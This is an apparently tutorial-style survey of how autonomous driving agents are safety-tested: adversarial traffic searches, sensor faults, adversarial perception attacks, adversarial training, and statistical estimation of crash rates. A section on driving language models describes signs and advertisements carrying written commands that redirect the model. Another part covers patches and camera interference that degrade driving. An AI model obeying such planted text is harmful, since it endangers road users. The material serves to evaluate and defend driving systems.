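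Xiao and colleagues use a stricter test. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, describes a careful and competent driver, and several computer models specify how soon and how hard such a driver brakes. CARS counts a crash against the agent only if the model driver would have avoided it. The regulation's own model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes that CARS found in nuScenes scenes, compared with 79.7% for a Japanese model and 97.1% for RSS. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none would have avoided 2.2%.

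CARS trained for crashes of this kind, so a high score by the regulation's model partly reflects that training. The other two models are a better check. CARS's share also fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts, where a driver who only brakes has fewer ways to avoid a crash.

Xiao and colleagues also tested STRIVE's crashes and found few that any of the three driver models could have avoided. Rempe and colleagues' figure of 86.8% came from a different planner, but the different definitions of "avoidable" probably explain much of the gap. A path chosen with hindsight can swerve early, whereas the model drivers brake after a delay. A tester should report which driver avoided the crash and what information that driver had.

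Assigning fault takes less work than running another driver, but it can mislead. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) separates crashes that were the ego vehicle's fault from the rest. When the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path, adversarial traffic raised its at-fault crashes from 0.02% of scenes to 19.5%, and its other crashes from 0.97% to 4.47%. But a vehicle repeating a recorded path can't brake, so it will run into almost anything that stops in front of it. Many of the at-fault crashes could therefore be easy for an attentive driver to avoid, which makes them weak evidence about an agent that does react.

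### Counting distinct failures

A search that has found one crash can easily find a hundred more like it by changing the numbers slightly. The 2024 road competition illustrates the problem. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, gave three tools three hours per run to make two agents leave their lane. BeamNG.AI is a rule-based agent that knows the exact shape of the road, according to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021). Dave-2 is a neural network. The table gives averages over six runs, with diversity on a scale from 0 to 1:

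| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Diversity, BeamNG.AI | Failures, Dave-2 | Diversity, Dave-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 |

OptAngle found over three times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as either rival, but they were the least varied, and it came last overall.

To measure diversity, Biagiola and Klikovits described each failure by four features of the 30 metres of road before and after it: the range of directions the road takes, its sharpest bend, how much the steering varied, and the car's average position in the lane. Half of the diversity score is the share of possible feature combinations that the tool's failures cover. For the other half, a program sorts the failures of all the tools into $K$ clusters of similar cases. A quarter of the score is the share of clusters that the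 tool reached, and the last quarter is the normalized entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the tool's failures in cluster $j$. Say there are four clusters and a tool finds 100 failures. If each cluster has 25, then $H = 1$. If one has 97 and the others have one each, the tool has still reached every cluster, but $H$ is only 0.12.

Rempe and colleagues cluster crashes between cars by the other car's direction and heading at impact, which gives groups such as head-on crashes and cut-ins. Corso and colleagues encourage variety during the search itself by giving a larger reward for a crash whose paths differ from those of crashes already found.

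However, a cluster may not correspond to a single fault in the agent. Weak braking could cause crashes in several clusters, and a single cluster of cut-in crashes could include some caused by late detection and others by weak braking. To separate these faults, the tester can take one crash from each cluster and change one factor at a time. If the same repair to the agent prevents the crashes in two clusters, those crashes probably had the same cause.

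### Why the share of failures is not a crash rate

In the cut-in example, two of the six runs ended in a crash, while only one in 200 random cut-ins would, because the search focused on cut-ins likely to cause a crash. To estimate how often the agent would crash in traffic, the tester would have to weight each failure by its probability.

Even random search can make failures seem common if it gets enough attempts. In the KING experiment, it had time for about 130 attempts per route and found a crash for two-thirds of the routes. If every attempt had the same chance of a crash, a chance of 0.8% would produce that result. A faster computer would allow more attempts in the same time, which would raise the share of routes with a crash even if the agent drove the same way.

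A search that finds no failures does not prove that the agent is safe. KING found no crash in 17.5% of cases, but a longer search or another method might have found one.

Old failures are also a poor measure of a new version of the agent. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 scenes in which KING made AIM-BEV crash but the expert did not crash, and kept a fifth of them for testing. The original agent had therefore crashed in every test scene. Further training on ordinary traffic alone reduced the collision rate in these scenes to 57%, probably because the adversary cars now followed fixed paths and an agent with slightly different timing could miss them. Adding the other crash scenes to the training reduced the rate to 29%. The hand-written traffic situations provide better evidence of improvement, because KING had not fitted them to the old agent. There, the collision rate fell from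 17.5% to 8.1%, whereas training on ordinary traffic alone had left it at 19.5%. The tester has to run the search again on the retrained agent to find out how easily an adversary can still make it crash.

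## Disturbing what the agent sees

KING, STRIVE and similar searches change the traffic around the ego vehicle. A tester can also leave the traffic alone and change the agent's observations: the camera images, the lidar scans or, for a privileged agent, the list of positions and speeds. The scene is no harder to drive, but the agent has a wrong or incomplete picture of it.

Natural disturbances, such as rain, glare, blur or a failed camera, occur without anyone intending to cause a crash, so the tester raises their severity step by step and measures how performance declines. An attacker chooses the disturbance deliberately, so to test against attacks, the tester looks for the most harmful one the attacker could produce.

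### Weather and sensor faults

A severity scale is easiest to interpret when it has a physical meaning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, set two levels of artificial fog to match visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres. They added the fog to camera images from 1,996 recorded drives and gave the images to Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains it in words. They also tested darker and brighter images and four levels of random noise.

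With the original images, the planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the recorded one, and the dense fog raised this to only 2.09 metres. But the fog moved 47.3% of the plans by more than 5 metres, on a measure that combines the shifts at all 64 points of the path. Five metres on this measure corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point. The average error can hide such shifts because some bring the plan closer to the recorded path and others take it further away. Faint noise had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it moved 18.8% of the plans that far. The test was open-loop, so we can't tell how many of these shifts the car would have corrected a moment later.

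When the disturbance also changed the model's explanation, the plan moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore suggest monitoring the explanations for signs of trouble. However, a car in real fog has no clear version of the same image to compare with.

Other severity scales are harder to relate to real weather. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) has easy, medium and hard rain for both camera and lidar, but it sets the camera rain with a density parameter in an image-editing library and the lidar rain with a rainfall rate, so the same level may represent different amounts of rain for the two sensors.

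For closed-loop tests of sensor faults, *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines severity as the share of the input that a fault destroys. Each pixel gets a damage value from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed), and the severity is the average. If mud hides 10% of an image completely and half-obscures another 20%, the severity is 20%. This works for very different faults, but it ignores where the damage is, even though mud over a traffic light matters more than the same amount over the sky.

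They simulated eight camera faults and five lidar faults on the 36 Longest6 routes in CARLA, with one fault per affected sensor lasting the whole route. Their own agent, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each part of the image and scan is, and gives the damaged parts less weight. The driving scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Agent | Camera disturbed | Lidar disturbed | Both disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
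| Equal weight for both sensors | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

An agent with only a camera scored 18.4 when the camera was faulty, so adding a healthy lidar with equal weight didn't help. Scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, which makes VG-SAF's lead over TransFuser less certain, but VG-SAF led in all three columns. The table compares agents under the same faults. To measure how much performance each agent lost, a tester would also need undisturbed runs on the same routes.

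VG-SAF had trained on the same thirteen types of fault, though not on these routes, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would handle a new type. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) has a better test of that. It trains on blurred and darkened images, then also tests on motion blur, heavy image compression and noise, which are absent from training. For each type, it subtracts the score with the disturbance from the score without it.

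### What an attacker knows and controls

A threat model states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the agent, and what the attacker can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the neural network's weights and can compute which change to the input would affect the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, but may be able to send the network inputs and observe its answers. Typical assumptions for four kinds of attack are:

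| Attack | What the attacker changes | How the tester sets its strength | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with the camera | Whole images | Intensity, and how many images it affects | Nothing about the agent |
| Printed patch | A small part of the scene | Size and position | The weights of the camera network |
| Misleading sign | Text in the scene | Wording and appearance | The model's instructions and its answers to test inputs |
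| False object data | Positions and speeds | Largest change to each number | The agent's whole network |

Attackers can also send false signals to a sensor. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes a laser attack on the recognition of traffic-light colours.

### The worst disturbance within a bound

Let $o_t$ be the true observation at time step $t$, $\delta_t$ the attacker's change to it, and $\pi$ the agent. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the ego vehicle crashes at that step, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, use, the attacker tries to solve

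$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \quad \text{with} \quad a_t = \pi(o_t + \delta_t), \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The expected sum is the probability of a crash, and $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses from the altered observation. The last condition limits the change to each number in the observation to $\varepsilon$. In an image with brightness values from 0 to 255, a bound of 8 lets each pixel change by about 3% of the range, which a person would barely notice.

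An agent that withstands every such change may still fail in fog. In the standard model, fog turns a pixel of brightness $I$ at distance $d$ into

$$I' = I e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right),$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ is about 3 divided by the visibility. Take a dark car with brightness 40 that is 50 metres away in fog with brightness 200. At a visibility of 100 metres, the car's brightness becomes 164, a change of 124, more than fifteen times the bound of 8. Even at a visibility of 500 metres, it changes by 41.

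Raising the bound to include the fog wouldn't help, because a bound of 128 lets the attacker turn any image into uniform grey, which makes every camera-driven agent fail. An agent that copes with fog may still fail under tiny, well-chosen changes, because fog changes the whole picture according to one or two parameters, whereas the attacker can choose each pixel separately.

A printed patch also fits the formula poorly. It can change a few pixels by almost any amount, but the same print has to work in every frame as the car approaches. A patch covers sixteen times as many pixels at 10 metres as at 40. Testers therefore limit its physical size and try it at many distances, angles and light levels.

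### From a fooled network to a crash

A successful attack on one part of the agent may have no effect on the driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tests published attacks that hide stop signs from the detector. The most effective one succeeded more than 70% of the time against the detector alone, but none made the full system run a stop sign at normal speeds for roads with stop signs. If the camera takes 20 images per second and the sign is in view for four seconds, a detector that misses the sign in a random 70% of images still detects it in 24 of them. Software that remembers detected objects needs only a few of those detections.

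Small errors can also add up to a crash. If false data makes a car accelerate by an extra 0.5 m/s² for three seconds, it ends up 2.25 metres further forward, which could turn a near miss at a junction into a collision. In a left turn simulated by Fan and colleagues, several steps of small changes in acceleration preceded the crashes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts an experiment in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system leave its lane faster than a driver could react. An open-loop test can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

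*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested white-box patches in closed loop against three camera-driven CARLA agents: TCP, NEAT and Rails. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it off course changed the paths that TCP's and NEAT's networks proposed, but the cars kept driving normally. Both agents have a rule that overrides the network when its path points too far from the GPS route. With that rule switched off, the attack on TCP succeeded, but NEAT still made its turn, probably because of the controller that converts the network's path into steering commands.

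Wong and colleagues turned off the simulator's lighting effects on these patches, which gave them an advantage over real prints. The GPS rule is only a partial defence. It makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town, but a tester would have to check the others.

### AD²: interference with the cameras

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras of two CARLA agents, TransFuser and InterFuser. Both agents combine camera and lidar, but InterFuser also has a safety controller that can restrict its actions. The attacker had no access to the agents' internals and could not send them test inputs.

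They simulated three attacks. In the first, sound waves disturb the motion sensor in the camera's image stabilizer and blur the picture. In the second, electromagnetic interference puts coloured stripes across it. The third changes each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 so that object detectors report "ghost" objects that aren't there. Each attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames per second. Without an attack, TransFuser had a driving score of 100 and InterFuser 74.2. With the attacks, the scores were:

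| Attack | TransFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghosts, up to 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghosts, up to 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Stripes, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
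| Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Constant blur severely impaired both agents. TransFuser had eleven collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck, and InterFuser completed only 9% of the route. Both agents drove better as the blur became less frequent.

The other results are much harder to interpret. All the scores come from the same 1,130-metre route, apparently with one run per setting, and under the older CARLA scoring rule a single collision with a vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 60. Three of InterFuser's attacked runs scored 100, better than its undisturbed run, in which it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues conclude that interference about twice a second is enough to make driving dangerous. TransFuser hit two vehicles under blur at that rate, but only repeated undisturbed runs would show how often that happens without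 an attack.

### Signs that a driving model can read

A vision-language model can read text in the scene, so an attacker can try to control it with written instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tests such an attack on DriveLM, a driving system that answers questions about the camera image before it chooses an action. The attacker can display a sign and try out inputs on the model beforehand, but can't see the model's weights or touch the car. A program searches for a sign that works in several images of the same place, since the attacker can't know exactly which image the car's camera will capture.

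The attack succeeded against DriveLM in 81.8% of cases, and in at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. A sign with a plain command often fails. In one example, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but drove on when the sign showed the same word in a different design. The 81.8% figure measures decisions rather than crashes, so a separate emergency braking system might still prevent some of the harm.

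*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a model that was told to drive ahead but turned right because of an advertisement reading "TURN RIGHT". The unprotected model also drove past a "Road Closed" sign. Training the model to ignore all text would create a new danger, because some signs matter. A defence has to teach it which signs have authority over traffic. The painted wall in Fail2Drive posed a different problem, because the agents failed to recognize it as an obstacle.

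### Training against disturbed inputs

Adversarial training exposes an agent to attacks while it learns. Most work on reinforcement-learning drivers disturbs object data instead of images. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CARRL for an unprotected left turn in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The agent reads 26 numbers: its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of each of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only its acceleration.

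CARRL alternates between training the agent and training an adversary. The adversary gets a reward only for a crash, so it has no incentive to make the ride slow or uncomfortable. It may alter the numbers the agent sees at no more than five of the 30 steps in a run, so it has to learn which steps matter most. Since attacked steps are rare, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also penalizes the agent if its response to the altered numbers differs too much from its response to the true ones.

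The table shows success rates under attack for several bounds $\varepsilon$, and the average speed without an attack. DARRL is an earlier adversarial-training method, and SAC-Lag is SAC with a Lagrangian safety penalty.

| Agent | No attack | $\varepsilon$ = 0.03 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.07 | Speed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.0% | 12.97 m/s |
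| SAC-Lag | 96.3% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 38.7% | 12.68 m/s |
| DARRL | 81.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 34.8% | 12.73 m/s |
| CARRL | 100% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 61.3% | 10.98 m/s |

These bounds may be larger than they look. If the distances, which reach 200 metres, are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.05 lets the attacker misplace a car by up to 10 metres.

The paper's main result is that CARRL lowers the collision rate by at least 22.66 percentage points (reported as 22.66%), with 38.67% for CARRL against 61.33% for SAC-Lag at the largest bound. But CARRL drives 15% more slowly than PPO when nobody is attacking. Some of its robustness may come from the lower speed, which leaves more time to recover from a bad decision. A tester could check this by limiting PPO to the same speed and attacking it again.

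Fan and colleagues, an overlapping team, had used the same left turn for an earlier method, IGCARL. Its adversary plans a sequence of changes over the whole run and can attack any number of steps. At a bound of 0.05, IGCARL succeeded in 87.2% of runs and DARRL in 68.2%. The difference is 19 percentage points; the 27.9% improvement reported in the paper is relative. At a bound of 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL (96.0% versus 97.4%). In normal driving, IGCARL succeeded in every run and was about 4% slower than PPO.

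DARRL succeeded in 98.5% of undisturbed runs in the earlier paper but only 81.7% in the later one. Its training evidently went less well in the later paper, so part of CARRL's lead may come from DARRL being poorly trained.

### Strong defences and weak attacks

A defence can score well because the attack was weak. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with TD3, another standard algorithm, seemed the steadiest of the rivals under a simpler attack that changed its observations at single moments. But it succeeded in only 5.3% of runs against the adversary that planned ahead, at a bound of 0.05.

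IGCARL's success rate rose from 74.5% to 87.2% when the bound on the attacker's changes increased from 0.03 to 0.05. The larger bound still allows every change the smaller one did, so the true worst case can't be milder. Unless the team retrained the agent for each bound, the adversary must have missed stronger attacks at 0.05, and 87.2% is too high an estimate of the agent's worst-case success rate.

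CARRL's advantage also depends on the attack. When Wei and colleagues removed the limit of five attacked steps, CARRL's success rate was no longer clearly better than that of DARRL or of a CARRL variant trained against constant attacks. Compared with that variant, CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions but a 6.5% lower success rate.

Testers can expose a weak defence by adapting the attack to it. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares overlapping camera views and successive frames to recognize their three attacks. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it had trained on the same three attacks, and the attackers didn't know it existed. An adapted attacker would search for changes that both disrupt the driving and look normal to the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that this would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This objection is reasonable for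 the blur and the stripes, but not for the ghost objects, which the attacker adds directly to the digital image.

To adapt the attack to an agent like CARRL, the tester freezes the trained agent and trains new adversaries against it from scratch, with full access to its network. An adversary from the agent's own training is a weaker test, because the agent has already learned to resist it. As with adversary cars, the tester should try several algorithms and report the agent's lowest success rate. Random disturbances can't replace this search. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which disturbs the text input of driving models, searches for harmful changes in its open-loop tests but makes a single random change at each step in its closed-loop test. The closed-loop test simulates driving more realistically but uses a weaker attacker.

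## Estimating how often the agent fails

A search can find hundreds of crashes without showing how often the agent would crash in ordinary traffic. Counting failures as the agent drives would measure that rate directly, but the worst failures are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving.

### Counting miles on real roads

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a failure, and that every mile carries the same independent chance of failure, $r$. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-r)^n$. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out any $r$ that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still possible satisfies

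$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, applied this to road deaths in the United States, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show a lower death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Injuries are much more common (77 reported per 100 million miles), so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

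A single death raises the upper bound to about $4.74/n$ and the required distance to 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% of its true value takes far more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 almost match the RAND figure. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that the company would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles, but that assumed 50,000 rides a week, and the fleet has grown a great deal since. Those miles include at least one death. A motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after the motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo car and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*.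 The Waymo car was apparently not to blame, but a fair comparison with the human death rate has to count this death, because the human rate also includes deaths in which a given driver was blameless. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The mileage also combines many software releases. As Koopman points out, the calculation assumes that updates never add defects, but the update behind the school-bus violations added one. The fleet drove about 14 million miles during the seven weeks of cited violations. If the count restarts with each release, even that many miles without a death would show only that the release causes fewer than about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit roughly 20 times the human rate. Road mileage is therefore good evidence of how safe a fleet has been, but poor evidence of how safe its future software will be.

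### Why random simulation is slow

A simulator can test the new release before it goes on the road, but drawing scenarios at random runs into the same problem. If the agent fails with probability $r$ and the tester makes $n$ runs, the standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{n\,r}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,r}}.$$

For a relative standard error of 10%, $nr$ has to be 100, so the tester needs about 100 failures, however rare they are. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that takes a million runs. With 30 seconds per run, as in the road-shape competitions, one computer would need almost a year. A hundred computers would finish in under four days, but at a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, they would need about ten years.

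### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. As before, $p(s)$ is the probability of scenario $s$ in ordinary traffic, and $f(s)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If $q(s)$ is the scenario's probability in the test, the estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i)\,f(s_i), \qquad w(s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

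If the test makes a scenario 2,000 times as common as it is in traffic, a failure in that scenario gets a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. If the agent fails in 20% of the test runs and every failure has this weight, the estimated rate is $0.2 \times 0.0005 = 0.0001$, the same 1 in 10,000 as before. Because all the weights are equal, the only uncertainty is in the 20%, which has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{0.8/(0.2n)} = 2/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ runs. To get this down to 10%, the tester needs 400 runs instead of a million.

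Real weights are not equal, and this can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that half of the agent's failures in traffic are cut-ins, which the test makes very common, and the other half involve a child running into the road, which the test makes only twice as common. The cut-in failures appear in 20% of runs, with a weight of 0.00025 each. The child failures appear in one run in 10,000, with a weight of 0.5. The true rate is still 0.0001, but about 96% of the time, 400 runs will include no child failure. The estimate is then about half the true rate, and its calculated error of around 10% makes it look precise. A single child failure would push the estimate to about 13 times the true rate. To get a real 10% error, the tester would need about 250,000 runs. Checking the spread of the weights doesn't help much, because the weights look equal until the first child failure appears.

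If the test never generates a type of failure, more runs will not correct the estimate. The method is only valid if $q(s)$ is above zero wherever a failure can occur in traffic. One precaution is to keep some ordinary traffic in the test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulator that picks the hostile car's manoeuvres from a weighted average of ordinary behaviour and behaviour that favours danger. This keeps every ordinary manoeuvre possible, though some may still be too rare to appear in a short test.

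In moving traffic, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its manoeuvres. If each manoeuvre's weight can be as high as 10, five altered manoeuvres can produce a weight of 100,000. It is therefore better to alter the traffic at as few moments as possible.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose when to alter the traffic. They first built a simulation of ordinary traffic from recordings of human driving. In the test version, the other cars behave as usual most of the time, but at certain moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

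Training such a network is hard because very few moments in ordinary traffic are relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore computed a rough upper estimate of the chance of a crash within about the next second, discarded the moments when it was negligible, and joined the rest together. They tested this on a simpler task, in which the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. The filtering removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

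For rate estimation, the network's reward for a run $s$ is

$$-f(s)\,w_{\text{new}}(s)\,w_{\text{old}}(s).$$

Here $w_{\text{new}}$ is the run's weight under the traffic the network is learning to produce, and $w_{\text{old}}$ is its weight under the fixed traffic that supplies the training runs. On average, this reward equals the negative of the estimate's variance per run, minus a constant, so maximizing it makes the estimate as precise as possible. When the network instead trained on traffic it had generated itself, the crash rate rose during training, but the resulting test underestimated how often the agent would crash in ordinary traffic.

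The next table gives the number of runs needed for a 90% interval of plus or minus 30% of the estimated crash rate.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
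| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among simulated traffic. The paper's speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times covers both the simulated and the track tests, and the evidence is much better for the lower end. On the simulated two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues made 234 million runs in ordinary traffic, where one in 6.3 million ended in a crash, and 3.15 million in trained traffic, where one in 310 did. After weighting, the crash rates agreed, including for separate types of crash. Nobody drove 25 million runs on a test track, so the speed-up there must have been calculated, and there is no independent check that 156 runs gave the right answer.

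The crashes on the two-lane highway also had very unequal weights. With equal weights, the formula above would give about 9,300 runs instead of 91,000. The speed-up counts only test runs, not the work of training the network. However, a second driving agent could be tested about 1,000 times faster using the same network without further training.

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the estimate has the same average as one from their simulation of ordinary traffic. It can still be wrong about real roads. Their simulation also varied only the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, so the estimate excludes failures caused by fog or a dirty camera.

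### Later versions

Most recent work on crash rates builds on this method. *TeraSim* (2025) uses the same kind of network to control how often dangerous events occur, and sets their natural frequency so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues propose that an independent body run two tests before a large launch. The first is similar to a driving-licence test, in which the agent passes or fails chosen scenarios. The second estimates the agent's crash rate by importance sampling. Neither test requires access to the agent's inner workings.

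Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This could cause trouble for the second test. If an agent fails in calm traffic, a test that concentrates on hostile manoeuvres will seldom include those failures, and each one it does include will carry a large weight, like the child in the example above.

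*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies *adaptive stress testing*, which searches for likely failures, and a method based on diffusion models to commercial software driving a truck on a highway. In the tests, another vehicle cuts in while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Both methods found failures where random sampling found none. This is good evidence that they can find rare failures in commercial software, but to estimate a failure rate from those results, the tester would still need a weight for each failure and some assurance that no important type was missing.

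### Runs that differ under the same seed

In many simulators, the agent can crash in one run of a scenario and drive through safely in the next, even with the same seed, so a scenario doesn't always have the single fixed outcome assumed so far. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that vehicles in CARLA took noticeably different paths in repeated tests with the same starting conditions and events. Collisions and a heavy load on the computer made the differences larger. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that small delays are enough to change the outcome. A neural network may take slightly longer to compute its answer, or a message between two programs may arrive late. If a command arrives a twentieth of a second late at 20 m/s, the car has already travelled an extra metre.

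Software engineers call a test "flaky" if repeating it can change the result. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports that 1% to 5% of its road tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and that the researchers discarded them. Discarding flaky tests is reasonable when collecting clear examples to train a classifier, but it would distort an estimate of the failure rate, because these tests include scenarios that the agent can barely handle.

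*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests in which each repeat has the same chance of failing from tests in which earlier runs affect later ones. The usual statistics apply only to the first kind. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures in tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo is not deterministic. The simulator also became slower and less responsive over a large number of tests, so earlier runs could affect later ones. Restarting the simulator before each run should remove most of this effect.

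The right number of repeats depends on the question. To test whether the agent handles one scenario reliably, the tester can use the road-mile formula with runs in place of miles. After three runs without a failure, the number of attempts per gap width in the parked-car test, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is at most 63%. Ten such runs lower that limit to 26%, 29 lower it to 10%, and 299 lower it to 1%.

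For a fixed number of runs, testing new scenarios gives a more precise estimate of the overall failure rate than repeating the same ones. Suppose the agent fails half the time in 20% of scenarios and never in the others, so its overall failure rate is 10%. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, while running 100 scenarios ten times each gives 2.1 points, because the result depends heavily on which 100 were drawn. Repeating a small random sample of the scenarios is still useful for measuring how much of the variation comes from the simulator.

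Rerunning the failures and counting only those that happen again underestimates the failure rate. In this example, the measured rate would fall from 10% to 5%, because half of the real failures would not recur on the second run.

Repeating a test also can't reveal an error that a simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping agent that drove the same road in three simulators. It failed in Donkey and BeamNG but passed in Udacity.

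### The probabilities behind the estimate

More runs reduce the error in $f(s)$, but the failure rate also depends on $p(s)$, how often each scenario occurs in traffic, and $p(s)$ is usually the weakest part of the estimate. For example, an agent might crash only in very close cut-ins, and in simulation it crashes in 20% of them, give or take one percentage point. If recordings of a million miles of traffic contain three such cut-ins, the best estimate is 0.6 crashes per million miles. But the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 0.6 to 8.8 cut-ins per million miles, so the crash rate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.75, however many more simulations are run.

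A traffic model can fill the gaps in the recordings, but it adds errors. Such models usually assume that a driver's next move depends only on the current positions and speeds, and they multiply the probabilities of successive moves to get the probability of the whole scenario. If a model overstates the probability of each of 20 moves by 5%, it overstates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of 2.7. Feng and colleagues' simulation has a move every tenth of a second, so 20 moves take only two seconds.

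Matching the simulated accident rate to real statistics, as TeraSim does, catches some of these errors. Yet the statistics mostly describe crashes between human drivers, who fail in different situations from a driving agent. A model could match the human crash rate and still be badly wrong about how often traffic produces the situations that this agent can't handle. The estimate also depends on how the other drivers react. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that simulated crashes often leave out the emergency braking or swerving with which people try to avoid a collision. If the simulated drivers never brake at the last moment, too many near misses will become crashes.

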